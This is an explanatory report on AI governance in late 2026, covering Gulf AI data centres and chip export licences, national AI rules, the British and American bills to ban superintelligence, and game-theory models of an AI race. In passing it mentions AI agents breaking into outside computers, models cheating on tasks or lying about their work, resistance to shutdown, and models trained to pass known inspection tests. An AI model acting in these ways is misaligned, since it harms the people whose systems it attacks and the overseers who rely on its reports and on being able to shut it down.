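In May 2025, during a visit by President Trump, the United States and the Emirates announced plans for a 5-gigawatt campus of AI data centres in Abu Dhabi. Its first large project is the 1-gigawatt Stargate campus, which Shamir and Khullar (2025) mention in *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance*. G42, an Emirati technology company with close ties to the ruling family, is building Stargate, and OpenAI and Oracle agreed to operate it.

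The chips come from American companies, so the Gulf states need American permission to buy them. The Biden administration had planned to divide countries into three tiers and limit how many advanced chips those in the middle tier, including the Emirates and Saudi Arabia, could buy. The Trump administration abandoned the plan in May 2025 and negotiated with governments individually. That November the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain, a state-backed Saudi company, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips each. Both had to meet security and reporting requirements meant to keep the chips from reaching China.

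That is enough for a frontier training run. Suppose that each of 35,000 chips completes 10^15 useful operations a second, and a company wants to train a model with 5 × 10^25 operations:

35,000 × 10^15 = 3.5 × 10^19 operations per second

(5 × 10^25) ÷ (3.5 × 10^19) ≈ 1.4 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 17 days

An export licence can therefore affect research in the Gulf more than any domestic law. If the United States refused to sell more chips, Emirati and Saudi developers would fall behind as their existing chips aged.

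Control over a model that OpenAI trained in Abu Dhabi would be divided. OpenAI would own the weights and decide whether to release them, while the Emirati authorities would control the land and electricity and have legal power over the people on site. The United States imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, and could presumably do the same to a model that an American company kept in the Gulf. By contrast, the Technology Innovation Institute, a government laboratory in Abu Dhabi, owns its Falcon models and has published their weights, so neither the Emirati nor the American government can take them back.

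In April 2025 Saudi Arabia's communications regulator published a draft law that would let some data centres in the country follow a foreign country's law. An American company might then work in Saudi Arabia mainly under American rules, which put few limits on training.

A company that sells its models abroad still has to follow the rules there. Moving a training run from Paris to Abu Dhabi would not exempt a developer from the EU's AI Act if it then offered the model to Europeans. The Gulf's lack of regulation matters most for models that a company uses only internally or offers only to local customers.

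### One model under five sets of rules

Suppose a company trains a general-purpose model with 5 × 10^25 operations, uses it internally for six months, and then offers it to the public as a chatbot, all in the same country. The table shows the main AI-specific rules in force in each country in early December 2026, plus copyright law where it affects training.

| | Training | Internal use | Release |
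|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching 10^25 operations or learning that the model will, if the company plans to sell it in the EU | Unclear; exempt if solely for scientific research | No approval; documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data, risk assessment, incident reports and security |
| China | No compute limit; an ethics committee must approve sensitive projects | Exempt from the rules on public services; ethics review may apply | Security assessment and filing before launch |
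| United States | None; the model is below California's threshold of 10^26 | None, for the same reason | No approval required by statute; federal testing is voluntary, but officials have used export controls |
| Britain | None; the company needs permission to copy protected works | None; testing by AISI is voluntary | No approval; testing by AISI is voluntary |
| Japan | Cooperate with the authorities, with no penalty; copyright law usually allows training | Cooperate with the authorities, with no penalty | No approval; cooperate with the authorities, with no penalty |

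In South Korea, the company would have to label the chatbot's output, but the safety rules would not apply because the model used only half the threshold amount of compute.

The answers would change if the model were twice as large. Above 10^26 operations, a big developer would have to follow California's rules, including those on internal use. California also counts later fine-tuning, so a company that kept training the model during those six months could cross the threshold without starting a new run. A developer could avoid these duties by stopping just below the threshold, but it would then have a less capable model.

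The law is weakest on internal use. None of the five countries clearly requires this company by law to tell the government what its model is doing during the six months before release. The British committee's proposals would cover this period by letting the regulator intervene during training and testing. Japan's amendment would mostly affect the release, since the company would have no outside users until then.

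## Bills to ban superintelligence in Britain and the United States

In late 2026 a developer could still train a model of any size in Britain or the United States without permission. Two bills from September of that year would make some of this work a crime, punishable by up to life imprisonment in Britain and up to 20 years in prison in the United States. The British bill mostly restricts what developers do, while the American bill also restricts what their systems can do. This difference matters more to most laboratories than how each bill defines superintelligence.

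### From a public statement to legislation

The campaign's main demand comes from the Future of Life Institute's statement of October 2025, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can do it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". According to the online article *Superintelligence ban*, the signatories include Richard Branson, Steve Wozniak, and the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The proposal is technically a moratorium, but it could last forever because nobody is responsible for deciding when the two conditions have been met.

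Senator Bernie Sanders first tried to limit computing power with the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), introduced on 25 March 2026 as S. 4214. The bill quotes both the 2023 pause letter and the 2025 statement. It would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres, including any site that develops or runs AI models "at scale" and any site of more than 20 megawatts with the dense racks or liquid cooling that AI chips need. If each chip uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and networking, a 20-megawatt site could power about 14,000 chips. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second each, those chips would perform 10^25 operations in about three weeks.

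The moratorium would end only after Congress passed certain laws and expressly lifted it. Those laws would have to require federal approval of AI products before release, prevent job losses from AI, share the industry's wealth with the public, and require union jobs and local consent for any later data centre. Many people who worry about superintelligence have no view on union jobs, and a company could satisfy the labour rules and still build something dangerous. The bill also does not restrict training in existing data centres.

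A less noticed part of S. 4214 would ban exports of chips for AI data centres to any country without a comparable set of laws. No country seems to have one, so the bill would cut off American allies as well as China. The Senate sent the bill to a committee.

Over the summer, AI agents from several companies broke into outside organisations' computers, which gave supporters of a ban a better argument than predictions alone. When Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced their new bill on 3 September, they cited these incidents and the companies' own promises. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by Sanders' office, says that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had each promised to halt or pause development if their models outgrew their safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic did pause some work in 2026, but they chose how long the pauses lasted. According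 to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence.

### Britain's Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, presented the British bill on 8 September. ControlAI, a non-profit group that campaigns against superintelligence, had published a draft the day before. Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, helped write the draft, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. MPs can present a bill with only a title and publish the clauses later, so the version before Parliament may differ from ControlAI's draft.

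The full draft, ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, has 42 clauses. Clause 3 defines a superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage national security because it can overpower, get around or otherwise defeat "relevant human authorities". These authorities are the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police.

This definition doesn't require measuring whether a machine is cleverer than people. A model that surpassed every chemist and mathematician would not qualify if the police could still switch it off. A fairly narrow hacking system might qualify if it could paralyse the government, though few people would call it superintelligent. It isn't clear whether a system must be able to defeat all four authorities or just one.

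Sobel's earlier proposal, described in ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, used a different definition. It covered AI that can autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight "and upend international stability". The September draft has no test of international stability, which would have been very hard to apply in court.

#### Resources, skills and accelerants

Under clause 3, a court could recognise superintelligence only once a system had already become a serious threat, so ControlAI wants to regulate three kinds of precursor.

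Precursor resources are measurable inputs that developers need, and the minister must list computing power as one. The draft does not limit how much of it a developer may use, but the main suppliers would keep a register of their customers, recording how much each one used and, if known, the purpose. They would also send regular returns to the government. Every supplier, not only the main ones, would have to report a suspicion that someone was using its chips to commit an offence.

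Precursor skills are abilities that suggest a system is getting close to superintelligence. The draft names four:

- breaking into computer systems;
- manipulating people into actions that seriously harm themselves or others;
- acquiring enough money to pay for infrastructure, staff or other resources;
- developing dangerous technology, such as biological, chemical or nuclear weapons.

The system must be able to do these things independently. It still counts as independent if human involvement is "nominal or perfunctory", or if people merely carry out its instructions.

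Developers would have to take precautions to avoid "material improvements" in these skills. The minister would write the details, which must include filtering training data and not rewarding a model for the forbidden behaviour. Developers would also have to manage other abilities that could carry over to these skills. This may be the hardest part, because a model that gets better at finding mistakes in software also gets better at finding ways to break into it.

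An improvement is material if an expert would see a meaningful increase in "the AI system's capacity". It's unclear what the expert should compare a new model with. A model trained from scratch starts with no skills, so any ability could look like an increase. Comparing new models with the best existing ones would restrict only the leading companies and let smaller ones catch up.

Precursor accelerants are research aims that would make superintelligence much more likely or feasible. The minister must include automated AI research among them, which the draft defines broadly enough to cover choosing hypotheses, writing training data and designing chips. The restriction applies if AI systems act with "material autonomy", meaning that they determine or materially influence the aims, designs or methods of the research, and no person has specified or approved those choices before each material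 stage.

Ministers could add more skills and accelerants if both Houses of Parliament agreed. They wouldn't need another Act to add a new field of research to a list that carries a life sentence. Parliament could reject an addition but normally couldn't amend it, and it spends much less time on this kind of regulation than on a bill.

#### Intent, recklessness and punishment

Under clause 7, a person commits an offence by intentionally doing something designed to develop superintelligence or facilitate it. Facilitating includes any activity designed to produce a material improvement in a precursor skill, and any work on a precursor accelerant. A researcher could therefore commit the offence without wanting to build superintelligence.

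ControlAI rules out three defences to the intentional offence: that the work was meant to bring benefits, that it followed a voluntary safety code, and that it was an adjunct to research for other purposes. Ruling out the last defence is almost the opposite of what the EU's AI Act does with its research exemptions. ControlAI probably wanted to stop a company from calling its main project basic science, but the wording also covers people who actually do basic science.

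A person could also be convicted for recklessness. A prosecutor would have to show that the person's work created a substantial risk of developing or facilitating superintelligence, and that the person ignored the risk or went ahead when a reasonable expert would have stopped. The court would presume a substantial risk if a precursor skill improved materially. If the developer had also ignored an official precaution relevant to that risk, this would normally prove recklessness. But following every precaution would not guarantee an acquittal, because the court would also consider warnings and test results.

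An individual could go to prison for life. A company could pay £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, plus up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day the offence continued. For a company with a turnover of £20 billion, the main fine could reach £2 billion, and the daily fine would come to:

£20 billion ÷ 365 × 0.05 ≈ £2.7 million

The court would also confiscate and usually destroy the model's weights, training data, code and hardware. People who are "partly responsible" for a company's offence would count as having committed it themselves, although judges would have to consider how senior they were. An engineer could escape conviction by showing all three of these things: that they didn't intend to take part in such work, that they could not reasonably have known about it, and that they took all reasonable steps to avoid it.

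Breaking the rules on precautions is a lesser offence, punishable by a fine that the minister would set. ControlAI's clause on fines mistakenly refers to clause 13(7), which covers the minister's duty to review the rules, instead of clause 13(9). Parliament could easily correct such errors, but they show that the text needs more work before people can face prison under it.

The timing also needs work. The Act would come into force three months after royal assent, but the minister would have six months to create a scheme that protects people who report their own accidents. For up to three months, a laboratory that discovered a dangerous ability by accident might have good reason not to report it.

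#### Inspection and reach

Inspectors could visit laboratories and test their models. They could also forbid the company to watch or record the tests. A developer that knew the questions could train its next model to pass. The minister could order a halt of up to six months if a precursor skill was approaching a dangerous level, even if nobody had broken the law. The minister could renew the order any number of times, but each renewal would need a written explanation to Parliament.

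The prohibitions would apply only to activities in Britain. An activity would count as taking place there if a substantial part of its technical, computational, operational or organisational work did, so the law could cover a London team that ran a training project on chips in the United States. The prohibitions would also bind the Crown, so the armed forces and intelligence services would have to obey them.

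The government would have to seek a worldwide ban, hold a ministerial meeting on the subject every six months, and rehearse its response to a superintelligent system twice a year.

#### What happened in Parliament

The government refused to support the bill. On the day it was presented, Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that ministers were "exploring" narrower measures against risks to national security. The previous December, the AI minister had told Parliament that the possibility of superintelligence must be taken seriously, but he didn't commit the government to a ban (Parallel Parliament). In the autumn, he claimed that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence.

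Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* explains that a private member's bill rarely becomes law without government support, mainly because Parliament gives such bills so little time. MPs often introduce them to draw attention to an issue, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026). The bill's second reading, a general debate by MPs, was due on Friday 13 November 2026. As far as public reporting shows, MPs neither debated the bill nor voted on it that day. This usually happens to private members' bills far down the list, and it doesn't show how MPs would have voted. The bill still helped to put the subject on the agenda, and on 18 November a Commons committee recommended a power to pause high-risk training.

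### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, numbered S. 5493 in the Senate, on 23 September. Their description of superintelligence had changed since they announced the bill. Their 3 September summary, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. By 23 September they described AI that exceeds human performance "across most domains", according to the press release in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. Both versions also cover systems able to disempower humanity, for instance by overthrowing the American government.

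The change from matching people to exceeding them matters because a ban on matching human ability might already have applied to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on the day of the announcement. OpenAI's president said the model might be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI about as capable as a person at most tasks. The newer definition is still hard to apply, since nobody has agreed on a list of domains or on which humans to use for the comparison. AI has surpassed most people in many written tests but remains worse than most at folding laundry.

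As in Britain, much of the American bill concerns precursors. According to Reason, an American libertarian magazine, the bill defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six, including the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development and one concerning hacking into computers. The sponsors have also named resistance to shutdown commands and the ability to develop biological or chemical weapons among the dangers they want to stop. The bill would ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any of the six characteristics, and would ban companies from using one internally.

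Advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment once the pause on training above 10^25 operations ended, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). In the long term, most frontier models would therefore require licensing of the kind the MONITOR Act proposes, and only the most dangerous systems would be banned.

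The new Department of Artificial Intelligence would have a seat in the cabinet and a board of scientific advisers. It would monitor frontier models throughout their life cycle, supervise the removal of dangerous abilities and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. The department would have to decide whether training a model to refuse dangerous requests is enough to count as removing an ability, since the model may still have the ability and users sometimes find ways around the refusal.

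Under Senator Sanders's bill, people who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes this as forcing a company to dissolve permanently and cancelling its charter. Under ControlAI's draft, British courts could destroy a guilty company's models and hardware, but the draft would not abolish the company.

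The American bill would also make it national policy to prevent superintelligence everywhere, through international agreements, coordination with allies and export controls. Unlike the data-centre bill, it wouldn't require foreign countries to have American-style labour laws to get access to chips.

Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, which would ban part of their employers' work. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said people "shouldn't be playing such games" with a technology that might go extremely right or extremely wrong. Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind who spoke for himself, thought an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current path. These endorsements don't show how common such support is among AI company employees, since those who disagreed had no reason to sign.

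President Trump told the United Nations General Assembly the day before the bill's introduction that his government would "only encourage superintelligence". He had also ordered officials to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in government documents. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* concludes that he didn't know the word had a specific meaning. An official who reads "super intelligence" in a federal document may now have to work out whether it means a machine that could overthrow the government or ordinary AI, such as a chatbot that answers tax questions.

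The bill had little chance in a Republican Congress, but Casar wanted the Democrats to make it a priority if they won the midterm elections, which they did.

### Four activities under both bills

The table shows how the two bills would probably apply to some ordinary kinds of AI work. For Britain it uses ControlAI's draft.

| Activity | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Training a chatbot above 10^25 operations | Legal with precautions, but risky if a precursor skill improves | Illegal during the pause; afterwards release needs approval |
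| Studying deception in a small model | Measuring it is legal; training a model to cheat people for serious sums may be a crime | Outside the pause; illegal if the model has a listed characteristic |
| Using AI to speed up AI research | Legal if people approve each material stage in advance | Illegal if the system can automate or greatly accelerate the research |
| Building a cyber-defence model | Probably a crime if training makes it better at breaking in by itself | Probably illegal if the model can carry out unauthorised attacks |

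#### Training a chatbot

A chatbot as large as the 405-billion-parameter model described earlier is above the American threshold, so its American developer would have to wait for the department even if the model turned out to be harmless. If it showed any of the six characteristics, the developer could not keep it even after the pause. The smaller model, with 70 billion parameters, would not be subject to the pause, but the ban on precursors would still apply to it.

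The British developer could start at once. It would rent chips from a supplier that recorded the transaction, filter its training data and test the model for dangerous skills during training. But larger models tend to be better at almost everything, including persuasion and hacking. If tests halfway through showed a clear rise in one of these skills, the court would presume a substantial risk, and the developer would need good reasons to continue. A company might prefer an American-style threshold, because it could at least calculate beforehand whether its training run was legal.

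#### Studying deception

Suppose a university trains a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens, so that researchers can learn how to detect when it lies:

6 × (1 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^10) = 1.2 × 10^20

This is about 83,000 times below the American threshold, so the pause would not apply. The ban on precursors might, because it concerns what a system can do, and a small model can have a dangerous trait in a form too weak to hurt anyone. Researchers who taught the model to hide from a shutdown command to test a detector might own an illegal system. Whether lying alone would make it illegal depends on how a court reads the words "could lead to".

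ControlAI's draft covers manipulation in more detail. To count, a model must be able to get people to do things that a reasonable person would expect to cause serious harm or endanger the public. Getting people to express an opinion doesn't count if the European Convention on Human Rights protects that expression. A model that lies about its cards in poker would be legal, and so would testing how often an existing chatbot misleads people.

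A team could be prosecuted for training a model to defraud pensioners, even if the aim was to help banks recognise such fraud. It would be deliberately improving a precursor skill, and neither the benefits nor its wider research on fraud would be a defence. A prosecutor might decide not to charge the team, and judges could consider its precautions in sentencing, but a university's lawyers would probably not let the university rely on such leniency.

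#### Using AI to speed up AI research

The bills would have their largest immediate effect here. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published on 30 November, describes how AI agents write and run code, repair research software and carry out experiments. In some projects, the agents also propose and test their own ideas. People still set priorities and decide which ideas and results to pursue.

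Much of this would stay legal under ControlAI's draft, because a person approves the main choices. An agent that spent a weekend inventing and testing training methods might need someone's approval at each stage, but a company could comply by having an employee click "approve" every few hours. The draft rejects perfunctory human involvement when it defines the dangerous skills, but has no such wording for automated research. Parliament would probably want to close that gap.

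Under the British bill, an accelerant is an objective, so a team could commit an offence by trying to make AI research autonomous, even if it failed. An American developer could try and fail without creating an illegal precursor, although the pause might still apply to its model.

The American text has no exception for human approval. It covers what a system can do, so a company that possessed a model able to automate AI research would break the law even if it never used the model for that purpose. In one respect, this would be easier to enforce than a rule about approvals, because inspectors could test the model without finding out who had approved what. Anyone who had downloaded the weights of such a model could also be in illegal possession of it, including people with no interest in AI research.

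#### Building a cyber-defence model

A security company might train a model to read network records and raise an alarm when something looks odd, and the bills would probably not affect it. A better defensive model finds weaknesses in the company's own software and, with the owner's permission, breaks in to prove that they are real. It could break into somebody else's computers just as well.

ControlAI's draft bill lists the ability to gain unauthorised access independently as a precursor skill. Training designed to improve this skill would be an offence, even for defensive purposes. The draft binds the Crown, so the ban would also apply to government agencies. If Andy Burnham's government passed the draft unchanged, it might have to drop some of the AI-powered cyber defences it is paying for. A model that needed real human direction for each attack could remain legal because it would not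 be acting independently.

In the United States, the company would have to show that its model couldn't carry out unauthorised attacks. It could try to remove that ability under the department's supervision, but this might also remove much of the model's defensive value. Attackers abroad would keep their models, so the two bills as they stand would probably do the most harm in this case. An exemption for licensed defensive work would help, though the government would then have to keep the licensed models from being stolen.

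### Does the American bill already ban existing models?

In Reason on 19 November, Del Schlangen argued that the bill would criminalise AI systems already in use. His best evidence is the sponsors' statement in their press release that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers. The bill lists both abilities, and either one is enough to make a system illegal. He also objected that the bill mentions recursive self-improvement only once, without defining it, and that people could go to prison for reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

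Schlangen is probably right about hacking. After the summer's break-ins, it would be hard to claim that today's models lack the capacity.

His claim is less certain for AI research, because "automate" can mean doing some of a job or all of it. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying how much Anthropic's models speed up the company's work. According to Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența artificială începe să-și accelereze propria dezvoltare*, METR found that AI could not yet make very significant, fully autonomous contributions to the essential stages of training. If "automate" means doing all of the researchers' work, today's models don't qualify. American courts tend to read an unclear criminal law in the defendant's favour, which would help a company that relied on this meaning.

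A model could still break the law by greatly accelerating the research. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in an earlier period. It ruled out larger training runs as the cause and thought that AI might account for about 80% of the acceleration, although it called this figure uncertain. If that means 80% of the extra speed, AI alone would have raised the pace to:

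1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) = 1.72

Reasonable people could disagree about whether a 72% increase is "great", but Anthropic's own words might make it harder for the company to convince a jury that it isn't. In the filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for progress that AI has "dramatically accelerated". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that this requires progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI helped much, with AI as a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

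Sanders and Casar don't seem to have answered Schlangen's objection publicly. At the bill's launch, Sanders said he would rather be called an alarmist than be asleep at the wheel. This answers people who think the danger is exaggerated, but not those who take it seriously and still find the bill too broad. Casar came closer to a reply before Schlangen had raised the objection, when he said the bill would "immediately halt" some dangerous capabilities, including the capacity for AI to develop new AI "instead of humans". The sponsors may mean to cover existing systems. If so, the bill's title is misleading, because many voters who support a ban on superintelligence may not realise that the bill could also outlaw a model they use at work.

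Casar's phrase is also narrower than his bill. An AI system that doubles the speed of a human team accelerates research without replacing the researchers. Congress could bring the bill closer to his description by banning only systems that do most of the research without people, and by dropping the words "could lead to". Owners of existing models would also need time to remove a forbidden ability or hand the model over, particularly since the department meant to supervise this doesn't exist yet.

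ControlAI's draft is less open to the same objection. It would not criminalise merely owning a model with a precursor skill, so a British company could keep running today's chatbots unless the minister issued an emergency order. The company would face difficulties mainly when it tried to improve them.

In an interview released on 11 November, Casar proposed a "skinny bill" for the new Congress, limited to recursive self-improvement, which he hoped some Republicans might support. The bill would have to define that term. CityNews' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) reports that some companies use it for any feedback from AI into the next model, while others reserve it for a fully autonomous process. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, pointed out that programmers have used one generation of models to write code for the next for years. The broad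 definition would therefore ban a routine programming practice, while the narrow one would let a company avoid the ban by keeping one person in charge of a thousand agents.

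## Whether one country's ban can work

An American ban on superintelligence would not stop a laboratory in Shanghai from building it, and a British ban would not apply to most of the companies that might. Supporters know this. Global News reported that Sanders thinks avoiding the most dangerous AI will ultimately take cooperation with China, and that he compares such cooperation to nuclear arms control during the Cold War. People disagree about whether a country achieves anything by stopping first.

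### The case for stopping first

The argument for a national ban has four premises:

- superintelligence could do harm that nobody can reverse, such as human extinction;
- nobody yet knows how to control such a system;
- a leading country can slow the whole field by stopping its own developers;
- its ban makes an international one more likely.

If the claims about the danger of advanced AI research are true, the whole world has a reason to stop it. The case for one country stopping alone also depends on claims about its influence on other countries, and those claims are weaker.

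*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from top AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, point out that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against much less likely accidents. But the survey measures opinion, and there are no past superintelligences to check it against. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% will mostly see a ban's drawbacks, including medicines that arrive decades late. The risk could still be large, but with this much uncertainty, two sensible governments could reach opposite conclusions about a ban.

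There is better evidence that developers cannot reliably control AI models. Users can still talk models into giving answers that their developers tried to prevent, and models sometimes cheat on tasks or lie about their work. A good objection to a ban is that AI might help with alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), in which case a ban would delay the best tool for the job. Scher and colleagues reply that an AI system weak enough to be safe may not be able to solve alignment, while a stronger one may already be dangerous. Neither side can prove its case yet, but a ban on new training would still leave existing models for safety research.

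Scher and colleagues don't think one country can slow the field for long. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If China paused too, it might take a couple of years for someone else to catch up. The six-month estimate could be too low if Chinese developers rely on copying American methods, since they would then have to find the next ones themselves. It could be too high if researchers and money left the United States for China. German limits on embryo research, for instance, cut the country's share of stem-cell papers to roughly half of what was expected, while the work continued elsewhere. The United States has more influence than Germany had because it can also withhold chips.

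A government that stops its own companies from doing advanced AI research is more believable when it asks a rival to do the same. But the rival might use the time to get ahead, and even one that wanted to stop would have trouble proving that it had stopped.

### The race as a game

Hunter Ash, who wrote a widely discussed version of the race argument on social media, said, "We cannot get out of this arms race even if we wanted to." *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a LessWrong post by a philosophy teacher, quotes and disputes this claim, using a simple model to show what Ash has to assume.

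Two countries each decide whether to build superintelligence or pause. Suppose a country gets 10 points if it builds first and keeps control, and −10 if its rival does. If the winner loses control, both get −90. If nobody builds, both get 0. When both build, each has an even chance of finishing first. With a 5% risk of losing control, the average results for one country are:

Build alone: 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−90) = 5

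Pause while the rival builds: 0.95 × (−10) + 0.05 × (−90) = −14

Both build: 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × (−90) = −4.5

| 5% risk | Rival pauses | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 0 | −14 |
| Build | 5 | −4.5 |

Each country does better by building, whatever the other does, so both build and get −4.5 instead of the 0 they would get if neither did. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A treaty wouldn't hold without enforcement, because each country would gain by breaking it.

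Now raise the risk to 20% and leave everything else alone:

| 20% risk | Rival pauses | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 0 | −26 |
| Build | −10 | −18 |

If the rival pauses, pausing is now better. This is a stag hunt, named after two hunters who can catch a stag together but only a rabbit alone. Mutual restraint is stable here if each side trusts the other. The game changes where building alone is worth exactly nothing:

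risk = 10 ÷ (10 + 90) = 10%

If losing control were 99 times as bad as winning is good, a risk of 1% would be enough. If the two were equal in size, the risk would have to be 50%. One reader of the post objected that a leader might expect superintelligence to save him from ageing and death, which would make winning enormously valuable to him. The post's author doubts that government leaders think this way yet.

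In both tables, a country does worst when it pauses while its rival builds. A unilateral ban therefore makes sense in this game only if it makes the rival more likely to stop. At a 20% risk, a government should pause if it thinks the chance that its rival will also pause is above 44%. At a 12% risk, that chance must be above 81%. A government that fears its rival more needs more assurance. If losing the race lowered its score by 30 points instead of 10, the 44% threshold would rise to 62%.

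Both governments also have to believe in the danger. If the United States put the risk at 20% and China put it at 5%, China would build advanced AI regardless of what the United States did, and the United States would then do better to build it as well.

Other researchers disagree about which game-theory model fits. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), from the research organisation RAND, found that countries tend to speed up when the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risk, and that cooperation becomes more stable when it doesn't. But its model assumes that one country is certain to develop the technology, and countries can choose only between normal and accelerated development, so it is of little use for judging a ban. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also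 from RAND, found that including risks that build up over time in a model could create conditions for cooperation.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) uses the race argument's own premise to argue against racing. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, the paper argues, then racing towards it makes war between great powers more likely, in addition to the risk of losing control. The paper concludes that the countries face a problem of trust.

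### Pausing out of self-interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, preprint, May 2026) presents the most relevant model. A country that races is more likely to win but has a 15% chance of losing control of what it builds, a risk that a country that pauses does not take. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, so the winner takes everything if W is 1. If a country loses control, both countries suffer a loss of C.

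The model also includes σ, which measures how unsure everyone is about what it takes to build superintelligence. Racing gives a boost of B = 0.15 ÷ σ, so a country gains less by hurrying when σ is high. For two equally advanced countries, the formulas come down to:

Keep to a mutual pause if C ≥ 0.5 × (W ÷ 0.15) × (1 − e^−B) − 1

Pause even if the rival races if C ≥ 0.5 × (0.85 × W ÷ 0.15) × (e^B − 1) − 1

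| Winner's advantage (W) | Uncertainty (σ) | Keep to a mutual pause if C is at least | Pause alone if C is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |

Even when the winner takes everything, a mutual pause is stable if losing control is at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Most people would rate extinction as far worse than that. If losing control is at least 8.9 times as bad, each country would pause whatever the other did. A smaller prize or more uncertainty lowers both thresholds.

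A clear leader may pause even when its rival does not. Suppose σ is 0.1, the winner takes everything, and the leader would win 88% of the time if both countries behaved alike. The leader would pause once C reached 1.4, but the country behind would not pause until C reached 3.6. Between those values, the leader pauses and its rival races to overtake it, as opponents of an American ban predict.

The results for a lone pause depend on an odd assumption. In this model, a "pause" means development with perfect safety, and somebody still ends up with a superintelligence. A country that pauses while an equal rival races even has an 18% chance of winning. Under a real ban, it would have none. With W at 1, the comparison would then be:

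Pause: −0.15 × C

Race: 0.5 × 0.85 − 0.15 × C

The loss from a catastrophe is the same on both lines, so no value of C makes pausing alone worthwhile. A mutual pause can still be stable, but if both sides get 0 when nobody builds, C must be at least about 5.7 instead of 1.6.

A lone pause could be worthwhile again if the remaining racer became more careful once it had no competitor. If its risk fell from 15% to 10%, pausing alone would be worthwhile at a C of 8.5 or higher. This effect may be the best argument for pausing first, but neither Roussel and colleagues nor the LessWrong post includes it.

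The 15% figure is also weakly supported. Roussel and colleagues derive it from surveys about AI in general, then apply it only to racing and assume that pausing carries no risk. If the risk from racing were 5% instead, the threshold for a mutual pause would rise from 1.6 to 2.9. They admit that a moratorium would probably be harder with more countries, and that a government may care more about the next election than about the country's long-term interest. The paper has not been peer-reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition. Anyone can check the paper's algebra, but its claim that governments increasingly fear losing control warrants more caution, because part of the evidence is President Biden's 2023 order, which President Trump has since revoked.

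### What enforcement would take

Judging by both models, a country should care most about whether its rival has really stopped. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues published a draft treaty meant to let countries check this. The United States and China would lead it and try to bring in every other country by offering access to AI infrastructure and, if necessary, imposing sanctions.

Countries would forbid training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the threshold for the pause in the Sanders–Casar bill. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train another model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 operations.

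To check this, governments would find the world's AI chips and move them into monitored data centres. Nobody could keep a cluster outside them with more computing power than 16 H100s, an Nvidia chip. Such a cluster cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip completes 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 16 of them manage:

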